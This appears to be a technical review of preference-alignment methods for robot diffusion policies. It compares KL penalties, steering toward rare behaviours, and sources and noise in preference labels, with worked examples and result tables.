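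| Method | Penalty against the reference | Fit to the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| DMPO | Reverse KL | Reverse KL |
| FKPD | Forward KL, as continued imitation | Logistic comparison without a reference |

FKPD changes the penalty and DMPO changes the fit, so both could improve on Diffusion-DPO.

The direction of the fit matters only when the network cannot match the ideal policy exactly. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example with three actions, whose ideal probabilities are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. The available policies are A, with 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, and B, with 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. B is closer to the ideal under KL(π‖π*), at 0.97 against 1.71, but A is closer under KL(π*‖π), at 1.17 against 1.50. The paper, which swaps the meanings of "forward" and "reverse" used here, concludes that using different directions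 for the penalty and the fit is often suboptimal. This supports DMPO's choice. Neither direction is always better in practice. In simulated humanoid control, *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) found that a forward KL fit sped up learning on some tasks but did worse on others that needed precision, such as balancing.

DMPO does not fix the falling probability of preferred actions. If u is the usual DPO margin, its loss is

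σ(u) log( σ(u)/(1 − α) ) + σ(−u) log( σ(−u)/α )

The minimum is at u = log((1 − α)/α), or about 4.6 for α = 0.01, so the margin has a finite target. But the loss still depends only on the margin. In the opening example, the policy that got worse on both chunks has a margin of 4.2 and a DMPO loss of 0.001, while the one that improved on the preferred chunk has a loss of 0.53. Fu and colleagues observed the same problem in training, where the error on preferred images gradually rose under both DMPO and Diffusion-DPO.

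The evidence for DMPO on images is also mixed. In Li and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore, an automatic judge, scored DMPO's image higher than Diffusion-DPO's for 73% of prompts from one test set. When Fu and colleagues reimplemented DMPO, its average PickScore equalled Diffusion-DPO's, although it did better on some other measures. They trained with a learning rate a thousand times lower than the one Li and colleagues report, which may explain part of the difference.

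### What a true forward KL penalty would do

FKPD's success does not show that forward KL is the better penalty in principle. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the best policy under each penalty for language models. With a forward penalty of weight μ, it has the form

π(a|s) = μ π_ref(a|s) / (λ − r(s,a))

where λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the obstacle example, passing on the right is worth 1 and passing on the left 0. At a weight of 0.12, the forward penalty leaves the robot passing on the left 9% of the time, while the reverse penalty leaves 0.1%. Forward KL makes it expensive to give up anything that the base policy does, including what the user dislikes.

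Forward KL is also weaker against unfamiliar behaviour. Suppose a faulty reward gives 2 for driving into the obstacle, which the base policy never does. Reverse KL gives an infinite penalty to any policy that has a chance of doing this. Forward KL doesn't directly penalize new actions, only taking probability away from old ones. With a forward KL weight of 0.5, the optimal policy would drive into the obstacle 70% of the time.

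FKPD probably avoids this because it learns only from recorded segments and never searches for new actions that score well. Its ablation therefore compares active training on the data with a reference term that has become an offset, so it doesn't show which direction of KL is better in general. Both penalties are meant to keep the policy close to its old behaviour, and *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such constraints make the result depend heavily on the quality of the reference policy.

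### The same failure in language models

Language models can compute the exact probability of a response, so researchers can check for this failure without relying on denoising error. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) call it likelihood displacement: the preference loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of preferred responses. This is harmless if the probability moves to responses that are just as good. But when they trained a small model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

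In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests, but refusal rates fell from 74% to 33% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 81% to 55% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely to favour the other. They traced the problem to pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly, which fits Fu and colleagues' condition on the gradients.

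Adding an imitation term on the preferred responses, similar to FKPD's penalty, prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate further. For robots, this suggests comparing clearly different motions from the same situation, such as a right-hand pass and a left-hand pass, since two nearly identical right-hand passes would be a riskier pair.

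*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses fell on test data as well as on the training examples. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) observed severe falls in these probabilities after a single pass through the data and reduced them by replacing the KL divergence with another measure. This supports Shan and colleagues' diagnosis but also shows that forward KL is not the only remedy. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar protection for an image model. It adds the model's errors on both the preferred and the rejected image to the DPO loss, which amounts to continued imitation of both.

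FlowCPO, a method from Han and colleagues, trains only by reducing errors. It trains the velocity network to match preferred samples. It also reflects the network's output around that of a slowly updated copy, and trains this mirror image to match rejected samples. In the one-output example, with the copy at v = 0 and the mirror image at −v, the two errors are (v − 1)² and (−v + 1)². Both are smallest at v = 1, so training stops at the right-hand pass. On images from the model's own distribution, FlowCPO beat the flow-matching version of DPO on two benchmarks, scoring 0.84 against 0.81 and 0.87 against 0.74. On images from elsewhere, the results were mixed, and imitating only the preferred images did better on several measures.

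### Evidence from real robots

Wu and colleagues' cosmetics-packing test of FlowPRO comes closest to repeating FKPD's finding on a real robot. DPO usually failed without added imitation, which supports FKPD's main claim that the reference term alone gives too little protection. But imitation alone did slightly better than imitation with DPO, and preference comparisons helped only when combined with FlowPRO's own penalty. The cloth-folding experiments in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* also found DPO no better on average than imitating the preferred folds. The real-robot evidence therefore favours continued imitation, but does not show that FKPD's way of adding it is best, because neither study tested FKPD itself.

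A decisive experiment would start every method from the same base policy and give each the same preference pairs, original demonstrations and number of tuning attempts. It would compare the plain Diffusion-DPO loss, DMPO, FKPD, FlowPRO's penalty and a baseline that only imitates the preferred behaviour. Without that baseline, a penalty could look good merely by cancelling the harm caused by training on preference pairs. The experiment should measure task success separately from how often the robot follows the preference, and track the error on held-out preferred actions.

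The comparison would also need about 200 real runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 80% to 90%. It would need more if separately trained policies differ much from one another. Wu and colleagues' main tests were larger than this, so a comparison of this size is feasible.

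## Whether steering can produce behaviour the policy rarely shows

Steering assumes that the policy already has the skill the user wants, which people who retrain policies doubt. *RoboPrompt* objects that reweighting a policy's own actions cannot produce a correction that is not among them. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) gives an example from its own tests, in which a robot that has to insert banknotes but has never flattened a bent one needs demonstrations and an updated base policy before steering can help. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, however, argues that a large policy often has the right motion but picks the wrong one. Both views can be right, because a policy may lack some skills and have others that it rarely uses.

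### What the tilted target allows

Suppose the base policy shows some mode with probability p, and the user values that mode at Δ more than everything else. Multiplying by exp(r/β) and rescaling gives the mode a new probability of

p e^(Δ/β) / (1 − p + p e^(Δ/β))

If the policy never produces a mode (p = 0), steering cannot produce it either, however large Δ is. Raising a mode's probability from 2% to 90% multiplies its odds by 441, which requires Δ/β = 6.1. Reaching 90% from one in a million requires Δ/β = 16.0, which is less than three times as large even though the mode is 20,000 times rarer.

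A sampler that starts from Gaussian noise gives nearly every action chunk some density, so exact zeros are rare in practice. *PrefPI* therefore uses the "effective support", meaning all runs whose density exceeds a small threshold. The formula still permits tilting the policy towards behaviour below that threshold, but this works only if the sampler reaches the behaviour and the network is accurate there.

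### Finding a rare mode

Selection finds a mode only if a sample happens to contain it. The chance that at least one of N samples does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A mode with probability 2% appears in 10% of batches of five samples and in 87% of batches of 100. If a task requires such a mode at each of three choices in a row, the policy succeeds 0.09% of the time with five samples per choice and 65% of the time with 100, even if the samples are ranked perfectly. For a one-in-a-million mode, a batch of 100 is nearly useless, because it contains the mode only about 0.01% of the time.

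*Unlocking Hidden Skills* tests this in a two-dimensional example. A flow policy was trained only on paths to the nearer of two objects, and then had to go to the farther one. Taking the best of 1,024 samples succeeded in 3.0% of 300 trials, or about three good samples in 100,000 if the rate per sample is the same in every trial. Adding learned offsets inside the network raised success to 88.0% after two optimisation steps. In a simulated kitchen scene, a robot asked for the butter picked up the wrong object from all 32 starting noises without steering, and picked up the butter from 26 of them with steering.

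The steered policy also received the target's position, which the base policy had to infer. On 62 difficult simulated tasks, the offsets raised π0.5's success rate from 5.3% to 20.6%, so most runs still failed. The offsets lowered success where the policy already did well, from 96.4% to 84.1% with reworded instructions.

Du and Song removed 99% of the switch-on examples from the base policy's training data to make that behaviour rare. Guidance still produced it in 40% of runs, and selection with the same dynamics model did worse. The behaviour's share of the training data may differ from how often the policy produces it unguided, but the experiment supports the claim that gradients can reach modes that a handful of samples would miss.

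### Aims outside the data

If a policy carries a bowl at 15 cm, give or take 1 cm, and the steering objective favours 30 cm just as sharply, the two gradients balance at 22.5 cm. This is lower than the user wants, and the training data contains almost no examples at that height. Stronger steering brings the bowl closer to 30 cm but makes the network's contribution even less reliable.

Du and Song explain that a strong gradient during denoising moves the noisy action chunk away from the network's training data, which makes the network's noise prediction wrong. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so the errors compound into jerky or incoherent motion. *VG-Steer* found that plain gradient guidance with a fixed step size did slightly worse than no steering on LIBERO-PRO. It also reports that its own method's gains grow with the competence of the base policy and vanish far outside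 the training data.

Du and Song also tried to steer a real robot towards touching a computer mouse. Its policy had learned only to arrange cups, although the dynamics model's training data included mice. Guidance doubled the number of times the robot interacted with the mouse, but it still interacted with the cup more often.

### Ranking runs and extrapolating

*PrefPI* sets out to go beyond the effective support using preferences alone, with no new demonstrations of the wanted behaviour. In each round, the robot performs a batch of runs and the user picks the best ones. The policy then trains with two kinds of input. With a preference label it imitates the preferred runs, and without one it imitates all successful runs collected so far. Classifier-free guidance combines the two velocities:

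v = v_all + w (v_preferred − v_all)

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary imitation of the preferred runs, and the simulated experiments with π0.5 used w = 5. The guided policy performs the next batch, and the cycle repeats. The paper calls this steering, but each round changes the weights, 467 million of them in π0.5.

As with any label, guidance ideally reweights the policy by the chance that a run earns it. Let U be how much the user likes a run and g(U) the chance that a run of that quality makes the selection. Since better runs are never less likely to make it, g never decreases, and the average liking changes with w at the rate

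d E[U] / dw = Cov( U, log g(U) ) ≥ 0

In the ideal version, more guidance therefore cannot make the average run worse by the user's preferences, but behaviour with zero probability also stays at zero. The real policy can go further because it extrapolates. If all successful runs carry the bowl at 15 cm on average and the preferred ones at 16.5 cm, the combined velocity aims at 15 + 5 × 1.5 = 22.5 cm, which may be higher than any run so far. Actual progress per round was much slower than that.

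| Preference | Change | Runs ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, finish faster | 25% to 38% faster | 400 |
| Simulated arm, carry the bowl higher | 65% higher | 320 |
| Simulated arm, push the plate further aside | 106% further | 200 |
| Real arm, carry the cube higher | 10.7 → 19.8 cm | 150 |
| Real arm, finish faster | 19.8 → 10.8 s | 150 |
| Real arm, throw the cube further | 4.5 times as far | 30 per round |

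The paper's introduction gives larger changes for the simulated detours, such as 15 to 37 cm for the bowl, perhaps after more rounds. In simulation, the strongest steering reduced task success by 20% to 30%. On the real arm, success stayed above 90% in most rounds, but progress in height levelled off, with three further rounds adding only 0.6 cm.

The comparison with other methods used Robomimic and gave each method the same number of preference labels. Neither repeated imitation of the preferred runs nor DSRL, which adjusts only the starting noise, changed the behaviour much. DPO changed it only after the researchers capped the reward for getting worse on rejected runs, and even then less than PrefPI. PrefPI changed the behaviour most on two of the three tasks, which were dropping a can further to one side and finishing faster. On the third, taking a detour while reaching for a cube, PrefPI's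 success rate fell to about 30%. FDPP took a larger detour and succeeded more often, but it had roughly twice as many robot runs to learn from.

Imitating the preferred runs did slightly better than PrefPI on two of three tasks when the aim was only to raise the success rate of policies that already succeeded about half the time. Extrapolation seems worth its risks only when the policy has to produce behaviour outside its current range.

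The failed detour suggests that the method is limited mainly by how much the base policy's behaviour varies. Across 250 runs of that policy, the detour varied by only 0.022 cm around a mean of 1.90 cm, so the best runs hardly differed from the rest. A controlled test confirmed that variety matters. It used two base policies, each trained on 100 artificial demonstrations centred on a carrying height of 15 cm.

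| Heights demonstrated | Height reached | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 to 17.5 cm | about 24 cm | above 85% |
| 14 to 16 cm | about 20 cm | about 50% |

The top 40% of heights average 1.5 cm above the centre in the wide set and 0.6 cm in the narrow one, so guidance has a clearer difference to extend in the wide set. Both policies ended well above their highest demonstration, which is good evidence that ranking can take a robot past its data. But the runs already vary in height, speed and distance, and each round can reward a little more. If a user wants the robot to stop and wait and no run contains anything like waiting, all the runs tie and the ranking can't guide the policy towards it.

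### Training on steered runs

Steering can also produce the data for retraining. Suppose a policy shows the wanted mode 2% of the time. Choosing the best of five samples raises this to 10%. If the policy then learns to imitate those choices exactly, the next round of choosing reaches 40% and the one after that 92%. Choosing the best of 125 samples from the original policy would give the same rate, but the retrained policy needs no selection at run time. If the original policy never shows the mode, the rate stays at zero in every round.

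*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* tests this cycle. Choosing the chunk closest to the drawn path, out of five, raised success by 12.6% on average in simulation and by 35% on real arms. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on the successful runs. With 656 simulated runs, average success over four tasks rose by 9.7% without selecting among chunks. Success on stacking blocks, the hardest task, rose from 31.3% to 59.2%.

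On real robot arms, training on 20 to 100 of these runs worked about as well as training on the same number of human demonstrations. With 50 runs of picking up a computer mouse, for instance, the robot succeeded 65% of the time after training on its own data and 60% after training on human data, a difference of one trial in 20. The main comparisons don't include fine-tuning on successes from the unsteered policy, so it is hard to tell how much the selection contributed to the data.

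None of this shows that selection finds rare modes. A policy that stacks blocks in 31.3% of runs already has the skill but is unreliable at it. In simulation, drawing more than eight samples brought little further gain, and the paper notes that the verifier can choose only among the policy's proposals.

*RoboPrompt* avoids that restriction because a separate model, trained on 500 recordings of the same kind of robot handling objects, turns the user's sketch, target point or rough direction into a draft. With no noise added, the robot executes the draft unchanged, even if the base policy would never have produced it. The system increases the noise from chunk to chunk, so the user's input dominates at first and the policy gradually takes over.

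The researchers retrained policies on an equal mix of successful steered runs and the original demonstrations. They tested π0.5 on inserting bread into a toaster, hanging up a cup and pushing a ball through a layout missing from the training data. After two to three rounds, average success across these tasks rose by 15.5%, and the number of human interventions per run fell from 2.86 to 1.60. On the bread task, averaged over three kinds of policy, success rose by 21.3% and interventions fell from 2.60 to 0.47.

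Some successful runs wander or open and close the gripper repeatedly, so a filter kept only those closest to expert demonstrations in behaviour and duration. On all three tasks, 20 filtered runs led to more progress than 20 randomly chosen successful ones. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users each made five attempts at steering the policy through the bread task. They got well beyond the unsteered policy and about as far as experienced users, but intervened more often. These 30 attempts show that beginners can use the system, but not how they would cope with harder tasks.

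Other hybrids bring in information that the base policy lacks. *Proxy Policy Steering* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains two small networks for each new task. One copies the frozen policy, and the other starts from that copy and learns from 50 demonstrations. The difference between their velocities, scaled by 0.4, steers the large policy. Success rates rose by an average of 55 percentage points over 12 tasks, including four real tasks that the base policy never completed in ten runs and on which DSRL brought no improvement.

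That result may not show new behaviour from the frozen policy, because a policy can be capable of every stage of a task and still almost never complete the whole task. If each of five stages succeeds 30% of the time, the whole task succeeds in only 0.2% of runs. The demonstrations may have taught new motions or just made existing ones occur in the same run, and task success alone cannot show which.

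In *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies*, Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv (2026) steer the policy toward action chunks that are unusual but still have some chance of working. A trajectory optimiser repairs the resulting runs in a simulator, and the policy trains on those that succeed. In a toy problem with demonstrations of right turns only, this method found an equally good left turn. Across eight simulated manipulation tasks, it raised average success from 78% to 88%. Without the repair step, average success stayed at 78%, so the gain depended heavily on the optimiser.

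### Counting before aligning

The evidence suggests that steering can produce rare modes if it uses gradients or learned offsets rather than a handful of samples. When a mode is absent from the policy, retraining or outside help is better supported, and the clearest gains came with demonstrations, an optimiser or a separate model that drafts the motion. PrefPI needed none of these, but it changed the weights, and it extended behaviour along a scale rather than adding a separate mode.

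Many papers do not measure how often the base policy already does what the user wants, so it is unclear which case they are testing. A behaviour that the policy produces 2% of the time will be absent from a set of 32 samples about half the time, so even the butter example does not show whether the behaviour is rare or absent. Concluding with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% takes 149 runs without an occurrence, and concluding that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. For a preference such as height, the equivalent measurement is the highest value in a large sample of base runs.

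A good experiment would train several base policies on data in which the wanted mode makes up 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the demonstrations, and measure how often each policy produces that mode before any alignment. It would then apply selection, guidance and retraining to each policy and report the gains over that initial rate. Du and Song did part of this for guidance and selection. A method that works at 1% but fails at 0% is drawing out behaviour the policy has already learned. One that also works at 0% must be getting the behaviour from another source, which its designers should be able to identify.

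## Where preference labels come from and how far they can be trusted

Much of the evidence for aligning policies with preferences comes from experiments in which a program rather than a person chose the better behaviour. The training loss works the same way in either case, and papers often call both kinds of label human feedback. *RoDiF*, for example, has "human feedback" in its title, but its labels come from a rule based on which mode each run belongs to.

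Programs can produce labels in other ways too. *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a learned critic to pick the preferred actions. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) computes labels by comparing the robot's runs with demonstrations. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead collected labels from people. Because the trajectories they compared were varied but all earned a high reward, those labels should reflect people's tastes more than how well the trajectories perform the task.

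| Source of the labels | Study | How the labels arose |
|---|---|---|
| Known reward | Shan and colleagues (FKPD) | A script ranked segments of simulated manipulation by regret |
| Known reward, then people | Hejna and colleagues | A script labelled the main tests. People labelled some further data, including one set by a single person |
| Learned critic | *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* | The critic chose among sampled actions |
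| Formula checker | *Logic-VLA* | A program found pairs of flights in which one satisfied a formula and the other violated it |
| Mode of the run | *RoDiF* | Every run in the wanted mode beat every run in another mode |
| Demonstrations | Luu and colleagues | The segment that made more progress won |
| People comparing | Chen and colleagues (FDPP) | Human judgements of 1,024 pairs of states |
| People comparing | Dong and colleagues (AlignDiff) | 100 crowd workers compared videos, one attribute at a time |
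| People comparing | Ng and colleagues | Users compared high-reward trajectories |
| People demonstrating | *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies* (2026) | People demonstrated preferred and rejected ways of folding |
| People correcting | Tang and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | An operator took over when the robot was about to fail |

Experiments with scripted labels can still show which loss best trains a policy to follow a given signal. The researchers know the right answer, so they can measure how often the policy reaches it, and they can corrupt a chosen share of the labels and repeat the test. FKPD's comparison of penalties is useful evidence of this kind. But scripted labels lack the inconsistency that comes from people getting tired or changing their minds, and they often fit the formula that the loss assumes.

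Replacing scripted labels with human ones can make results better or worse. Hejna and colleagues got mixed results with human labels, while AlignDiff did better with them on two of its three robots. Scripted experiments therefore can't show how many labels a user would have to give, or whether the user would like the robot's behaviour afterwards.

### Counting labels as votes

People make labeling mistakes, and DPO is sensitive to them. If two out of ten labels are wrong, a policy that matches the user's real wishes agrees with only eight, so a loss that penalizes disagreement with any of the ten pushes training away from that policy.

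RoDiF's loss asks only for enough agreement. Let u_i be the DPO margin for comparison i, which is positive when the policy agrees with the label. DPO adds up −log σ(u_i) over all N comparisons. At the settings used in the experiments, RoDiF minimises

L = −log σ( Σ_i σ(u_i) − ν(1 − γ)N )

Each σ(u_i) is a soft vote, close to 1 if the policy agrees with the label and close to 0 if it disagrees. The tolerance γ is an estimate of the largest share of labels that could be wrong, and ν is a scaling factor close to 1. With γ = 0.2, a policy needs about eight votes out of ten to pass the test. For a version where each vote is exactly 0 or 1, the paper proves that the policy matching the user always passes if γ is at least the true share of wrong labels. Other policies may also pass, and a higher tolerance allows more of them to.

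The soft votes also limit the damage from any single label. Suppose a wrong label has a margin of −5, which means the policy strongly ranks the pair in the opposite order. The slope of DPO's loss there is 0.99, close to its maximum, so the wrong label still has a strong effect on training. The slope of the vote is 0.007, about 150 times smaller. A correct label with a margin of −5 loses its influence in the same way. This matters little at the start of training, when every margin is zero and every vote counts as one half.

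The experiments used five simulated tasks from the D3IL benchmark. In one task, Avoid, the robot had to pass obstacles on the left, which the base policy did in about a fifth of its runs. The researchers simulated mistakes by flipping randomly chosen labels. The table shows how often the robot's behaviour matched the desired mode.

| Task | Base policy | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Runs per evaluation |
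|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 100 |
| Pushing | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% | 100 |
| Sorting | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% | 50 |
| Aligning | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% | 20 |
| Stacking | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% | 20 |

On Avoid, the loss was almost completely robust to the flipped labels, and task success also rose, from 78% to between 84% and 88%. On Sorting, even clean labels moved the policy only from 23% to 38%. This may be partly because the tolerance was 0.45 on this task, so training has much less effect once the average vote rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. But ordinary DPO did about as well as RoDiF with clean labels, so the policy is probably also harder to steer on Sorting.

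High agreement with preferences doesn't always mean useful behaviour. In the Aligning task, the robot pushed the box from the preferred side in 90% of runs but got it to the target in only 12%. Flipped labels seem to do more harm in Stacking than in Avoid, but with 20 runs per evaluation and a spread of about ten percentage points, the drop in Stacking could be due to chance.

On Avoid, the paper also compares RoDiF with three losses from language model research. CPO adds imitation of the preferred runs, IPO targets a fixed margin, and SimPO requires a minimum margin and drops the reference policy.

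| Method | Wanted mode, no labels flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| CPO | 69% | 70% | 71% |
| IPO | 63% | 47% | 58% |
| SimPO | 43% | 9% | 21% |

RoDiF did best throughout, but the table doesn't show that vote counting is the only protection against bad labels. CPO lost nothing when labels were flipped, though it steered less strongly to begin with. SimPO did badly even with clean labels, completing the task in 43% of runs against the base policy's 78%, which suggests that the loss or its settings suited the task poorly. Both IPO and SimPO did better with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%, so some of the differences must be due to chance. The paper's comparison with standard DPO tests vote counting more fairly because all other settings are identical. RoDiF and DPO performed similarly with clean labels, but RoDiF held up better as more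 labels were flipped.

On Avoid and Pushing, RoDiF also set the tolerance according to the known error rate, which a real user would not have. It used 0 for clean labels, 0.3 for 20% flipped and 0.4 for 30%. In a separate test on Avoid with 20% of labels flipped, RoDiF found that the tolerance should equal the error rate or slightly exceed it. On the other three tasks, it kept the tolerance at 0.45 whatever the error rate, which is closer to how someone would have to use the method in practice.

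Random flips are also easier to withstand than human errors. The 400 labels for Avoid came from comparing each of 20 left-hand runs with each of 20 right-hand runs. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, a left-hand run still wins about 14 of its 20 comparisons, and fewer than 2% of the runs have more wrong labels than right ones. A person who misjudges a run, perhaps because the camera angle hid a collision, will probably misjudge it in every comparison. The experiment could have simulated this by flipping all the labels of certain runs.

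The pairing also affects how many labels the method seems to need. The paper reports that ten pairs were enough to reach 76% agreement on Pushing, but a figure caption describes ten preferred and ten rejected runs, which would make 100 pairs if every preferred run were paired with every rejected one. Sorting 20 runs into two groups is still very little work for a user.

When the researchers flipped more than half of the labels on Pushing, the policy learned the opposite mode. No method that relies on the labels alone could avoid this, because nothing in the labels shows that most of them are wrong.

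### When users want different things

*RoDiF* lists annotator disagreement, fatigue and error as causes of corrupted labels. But if 30% of users sincerely want the robot to pass on the right, their labels are not mistakes, and a policy trained with a tolerance of 0.3 for corrupted labels can ignore all of them.

*Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* (Miao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses preference data that come from people with different backgrounds. Its method, Diff-UAPA, updates the policy as preferences arrive from one user group after another. It needs no reward model and assumes, like contrastive preference learning, that people judge segments by regret. At each update it looks for the most probable policy given the new labels and a prior, which represents what was believed before those labels arrived. The prior is a Beta distribution, a standard way of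 describing uncertainty about a probability.

Two of the same researchers had already used a Beta prior to learn rewards. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, let φ be the chance that a run beats an average one. The prior's density is proportional to φ^(a−1) (1 − φ)^(b−1). The reward is the log-odds, r = log(φ/(1 − φ)), and rewriting the density in terms of r multiplies it by φ(1 − φ). That leaves

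φ^a (1 − φ)^b

which is the probability of winning a comparisons against an average run and losing b. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding that many wins and losses to the data.

Suppose one run won both of its comparisons and another won 40 out of 50, all against average opponents. Without a prior, the first run's estimated chance of winning is 100% and its reward is infinite. With a = b = 2, its chance falls to 4/6, or 67%, while the second run's is 42/54, or 78%, so the run with more evidence now ranks higher. Xu and colleagues learn a and b for each run from the labels, so that the prior becomes more confident as votes accumulate.

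Miao and colleagues tested Diff-UAPA in simulation and on real robots with various preference configurations, and report that it aligned the policy reliably and reduced the influence of inconsistent preferences across groups. This helps if the inconsistency is noise around a shared preference, but if the groups want different things, some users may get less of what they asked for.

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a single number. More data can remove that uncertainty without resolving disagreement among users. Suppose 60 users want the robot to pass on the left and 40 want it to pass on the right. Asking a thousand times as many people would establish very precisely that 60% prefer the left, but the other 40% would still want it to pass on the right.

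The robot's behavior then depends on settings that look purely technical. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60–40 split corresponds to a reward difference of log(60/40), about 0.41. If the base policy uses both routes equally, the tilted policy passes on the left in 60% of runs at β = 1 and in 98% at β = 0.1. The researcher may have chosen β to protect the policy's skills, but it also determines how often the robot follows a modest majority's preference over everyone else's.

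Adapting to one group at a time requires deciding how much earlier votes should count. Suppose the 60 users come first and their votes form the prior. At full weight, the final estimate is still 60% for the left. If each earlier vote counts one sixth as much as a new one, the left has the equivalent of 10 votes against 40, and the estimate falls to 20%. Either choice could be reasonable. Discounting old votes makes sense if people's wishes change, but it lets a smaller group overrule a larger one because it arrived later.

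Compromise is less necessary when each user has their own robot. Ng and colleagues train a single diffusion planner for everyone and a small network that summarises a whole trajectory as a short vector. The planner learns to generate motion that fits the vector. For a new user, they freeze the planner and adjust only the vector until it fits that person's labels. They report that this matched human preferences more accurately, and with less data, than learning a reward and fine-tuning the planner.

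AlignDiff avoids part of the problem by having crowd workers compare robots on attributes such as speed, rather than judge which robot was better. People who disagree about how fast a robot should move can still agree on which one is moving faster, so their labels can train the same model, and each person can then request a different speed.

People also differ in how they express uncertainty, so "fairly sure" may not mean the same thing from two users. In *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025) calibrate each user's stated uncertainty before combining it with their preferences, and report better predictions and higher user ratings. Their method doesn't use a diffusion policy, but the same calibration could help train one on several people's preferences.

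None of this determines what a robot in a shared kitchen should do when its users disagree. The users could follow the majority, take turns, or let anyone rule out behaviour they find unacceptable. Someone has to choose one of these rules, and it would be better to do so openly than by setting the value of β.

### Labels computed from progress

Luu and colleagues remove people from the labelling. Their method, progress-guided preference generation (PGPG), collects 500 runs from a base policy that succeeds about 40% of the time. It then compares segments of these runs and of about 120 demonstrations (80 for one task), and labels as preferred the segment that made more progress toward the end of a demonstration.

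To measure progress, PGPG uses a technique called ordered coverage. It treats the images in a demonstration as subgoals to reach in order. Let o_t be the robot's camera image at time t and õ_j the demonstration's image j, both encoded by a pretrained vision network. The match between them is

P_(t,j) = exp(−λ ‖o_t − õ_j‖)

where λ sets how quickly the match falls with distance. The coverage C_(t,j) estimates how well the robot has completed subgoals 1 to j in the right order by time t. It is the larger of two numbers. One is the coverage of the same subgoal a step earlier, which keeps credit already earned. The other is the current match with subgoal j multiplied by the coverage of subgoal j − 1, which gives credit for reaching subgoal j only to the extent that the robot has covered the earlier ones. If J is the last image, the progress score at time t is C_(t,J−1) P_(t,J).

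Suppose a demonstration consists of three images of the robot reaching for a cube, grasping it and lifting it. Let the match be 0.9 when the robot is at a subgoal and 0.1 when it isn't. A run that does all three in order scores 0.9³, or 0.73. A run that reaches for the cube and raises the gripper without grasping it scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.08.

These scores are cumulative, which causes trouble when comparing segments. If a robot has reached a score of 0.9 and does nothing for ten steps, its scores add up to 9. If another robot climbs steadily from 0 to 0.5 in ten steps, its scores add up to 2.75, so the idle segment would win. Marginal scoring instead takes the score at the end of the segment minus the score just before it began, which gives 0 for the idle robot and 0.5 for the other. (The paper says that the score never decreases, but only the coverage has that property. The last factor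 falls if the robot moves away from the final image.)

PGPG then trains the policy with a version of contrastive preference learning that uses denoising error or velocity error. The table shows the diffusion policy's success rates on the five Robomimic tasks, which range from lifting a cube to assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. The researchers used Robometer, a large pretrained model that estimates progress from video, as an alternative source of labels.

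| Task | Base policy | Summed progress scores | Marginal scores (PGPG) | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 44% | 32% | 97% | 39% |
| Can | 43% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Square | 39% | 42% | 72% | 40% |
| Transport | about 40% | 47% | 59% | 28% |
| Tool Hang | about 40% | 41% | 56% | 31% |

Marginal scoring made a large difference, and without it the policy got worse on Lift. PGPG also computed its scores about 31 times faster than Robometer. The researchers repeated the training with labels from the benchmark's own reward. PGPG's labels worked as well as these on Lift, Can and Square, except with a flow-matching policy on Square. They worked better on the other two tasks, where the reward is too sparse to separate most segments. So a program can replace the reward as a source of labels, at least when the aim is to complete the task.

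The method also worked on GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model with three billion parameters, using five demonstrations and 20 runs for each of ten tasks. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%, compared with 64.8% for imitating the demonstrations and successful runs. Ranking the policy's attempts did not teach it to put two coffee pots on a stove. None of its 20 runs on that task had succeeded, and its success rate afterwards was still about 1%.

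PGPG uses a threshold to discard comparisons whose two scores are too close. Raising it makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. In the tests, policies did best at a moderate threshold of 0.6. At 0.95, the labels were almost perfect, but so few remained that performance dropped sharply. A larger set of labels can be more useful even if it is less accurate. If errors are independent, the usefulness of N labels with accuracy p is roughly proportional to N(2p − 1)². By this measure, 5,000 labels that are 75% accurate are as useful as 1,250 perfect ones, while 1,000 labels that are 95% accurate are as useful as only 810. A high threshold also keeps mainly the obvious comparisons, which may teach the policy less.

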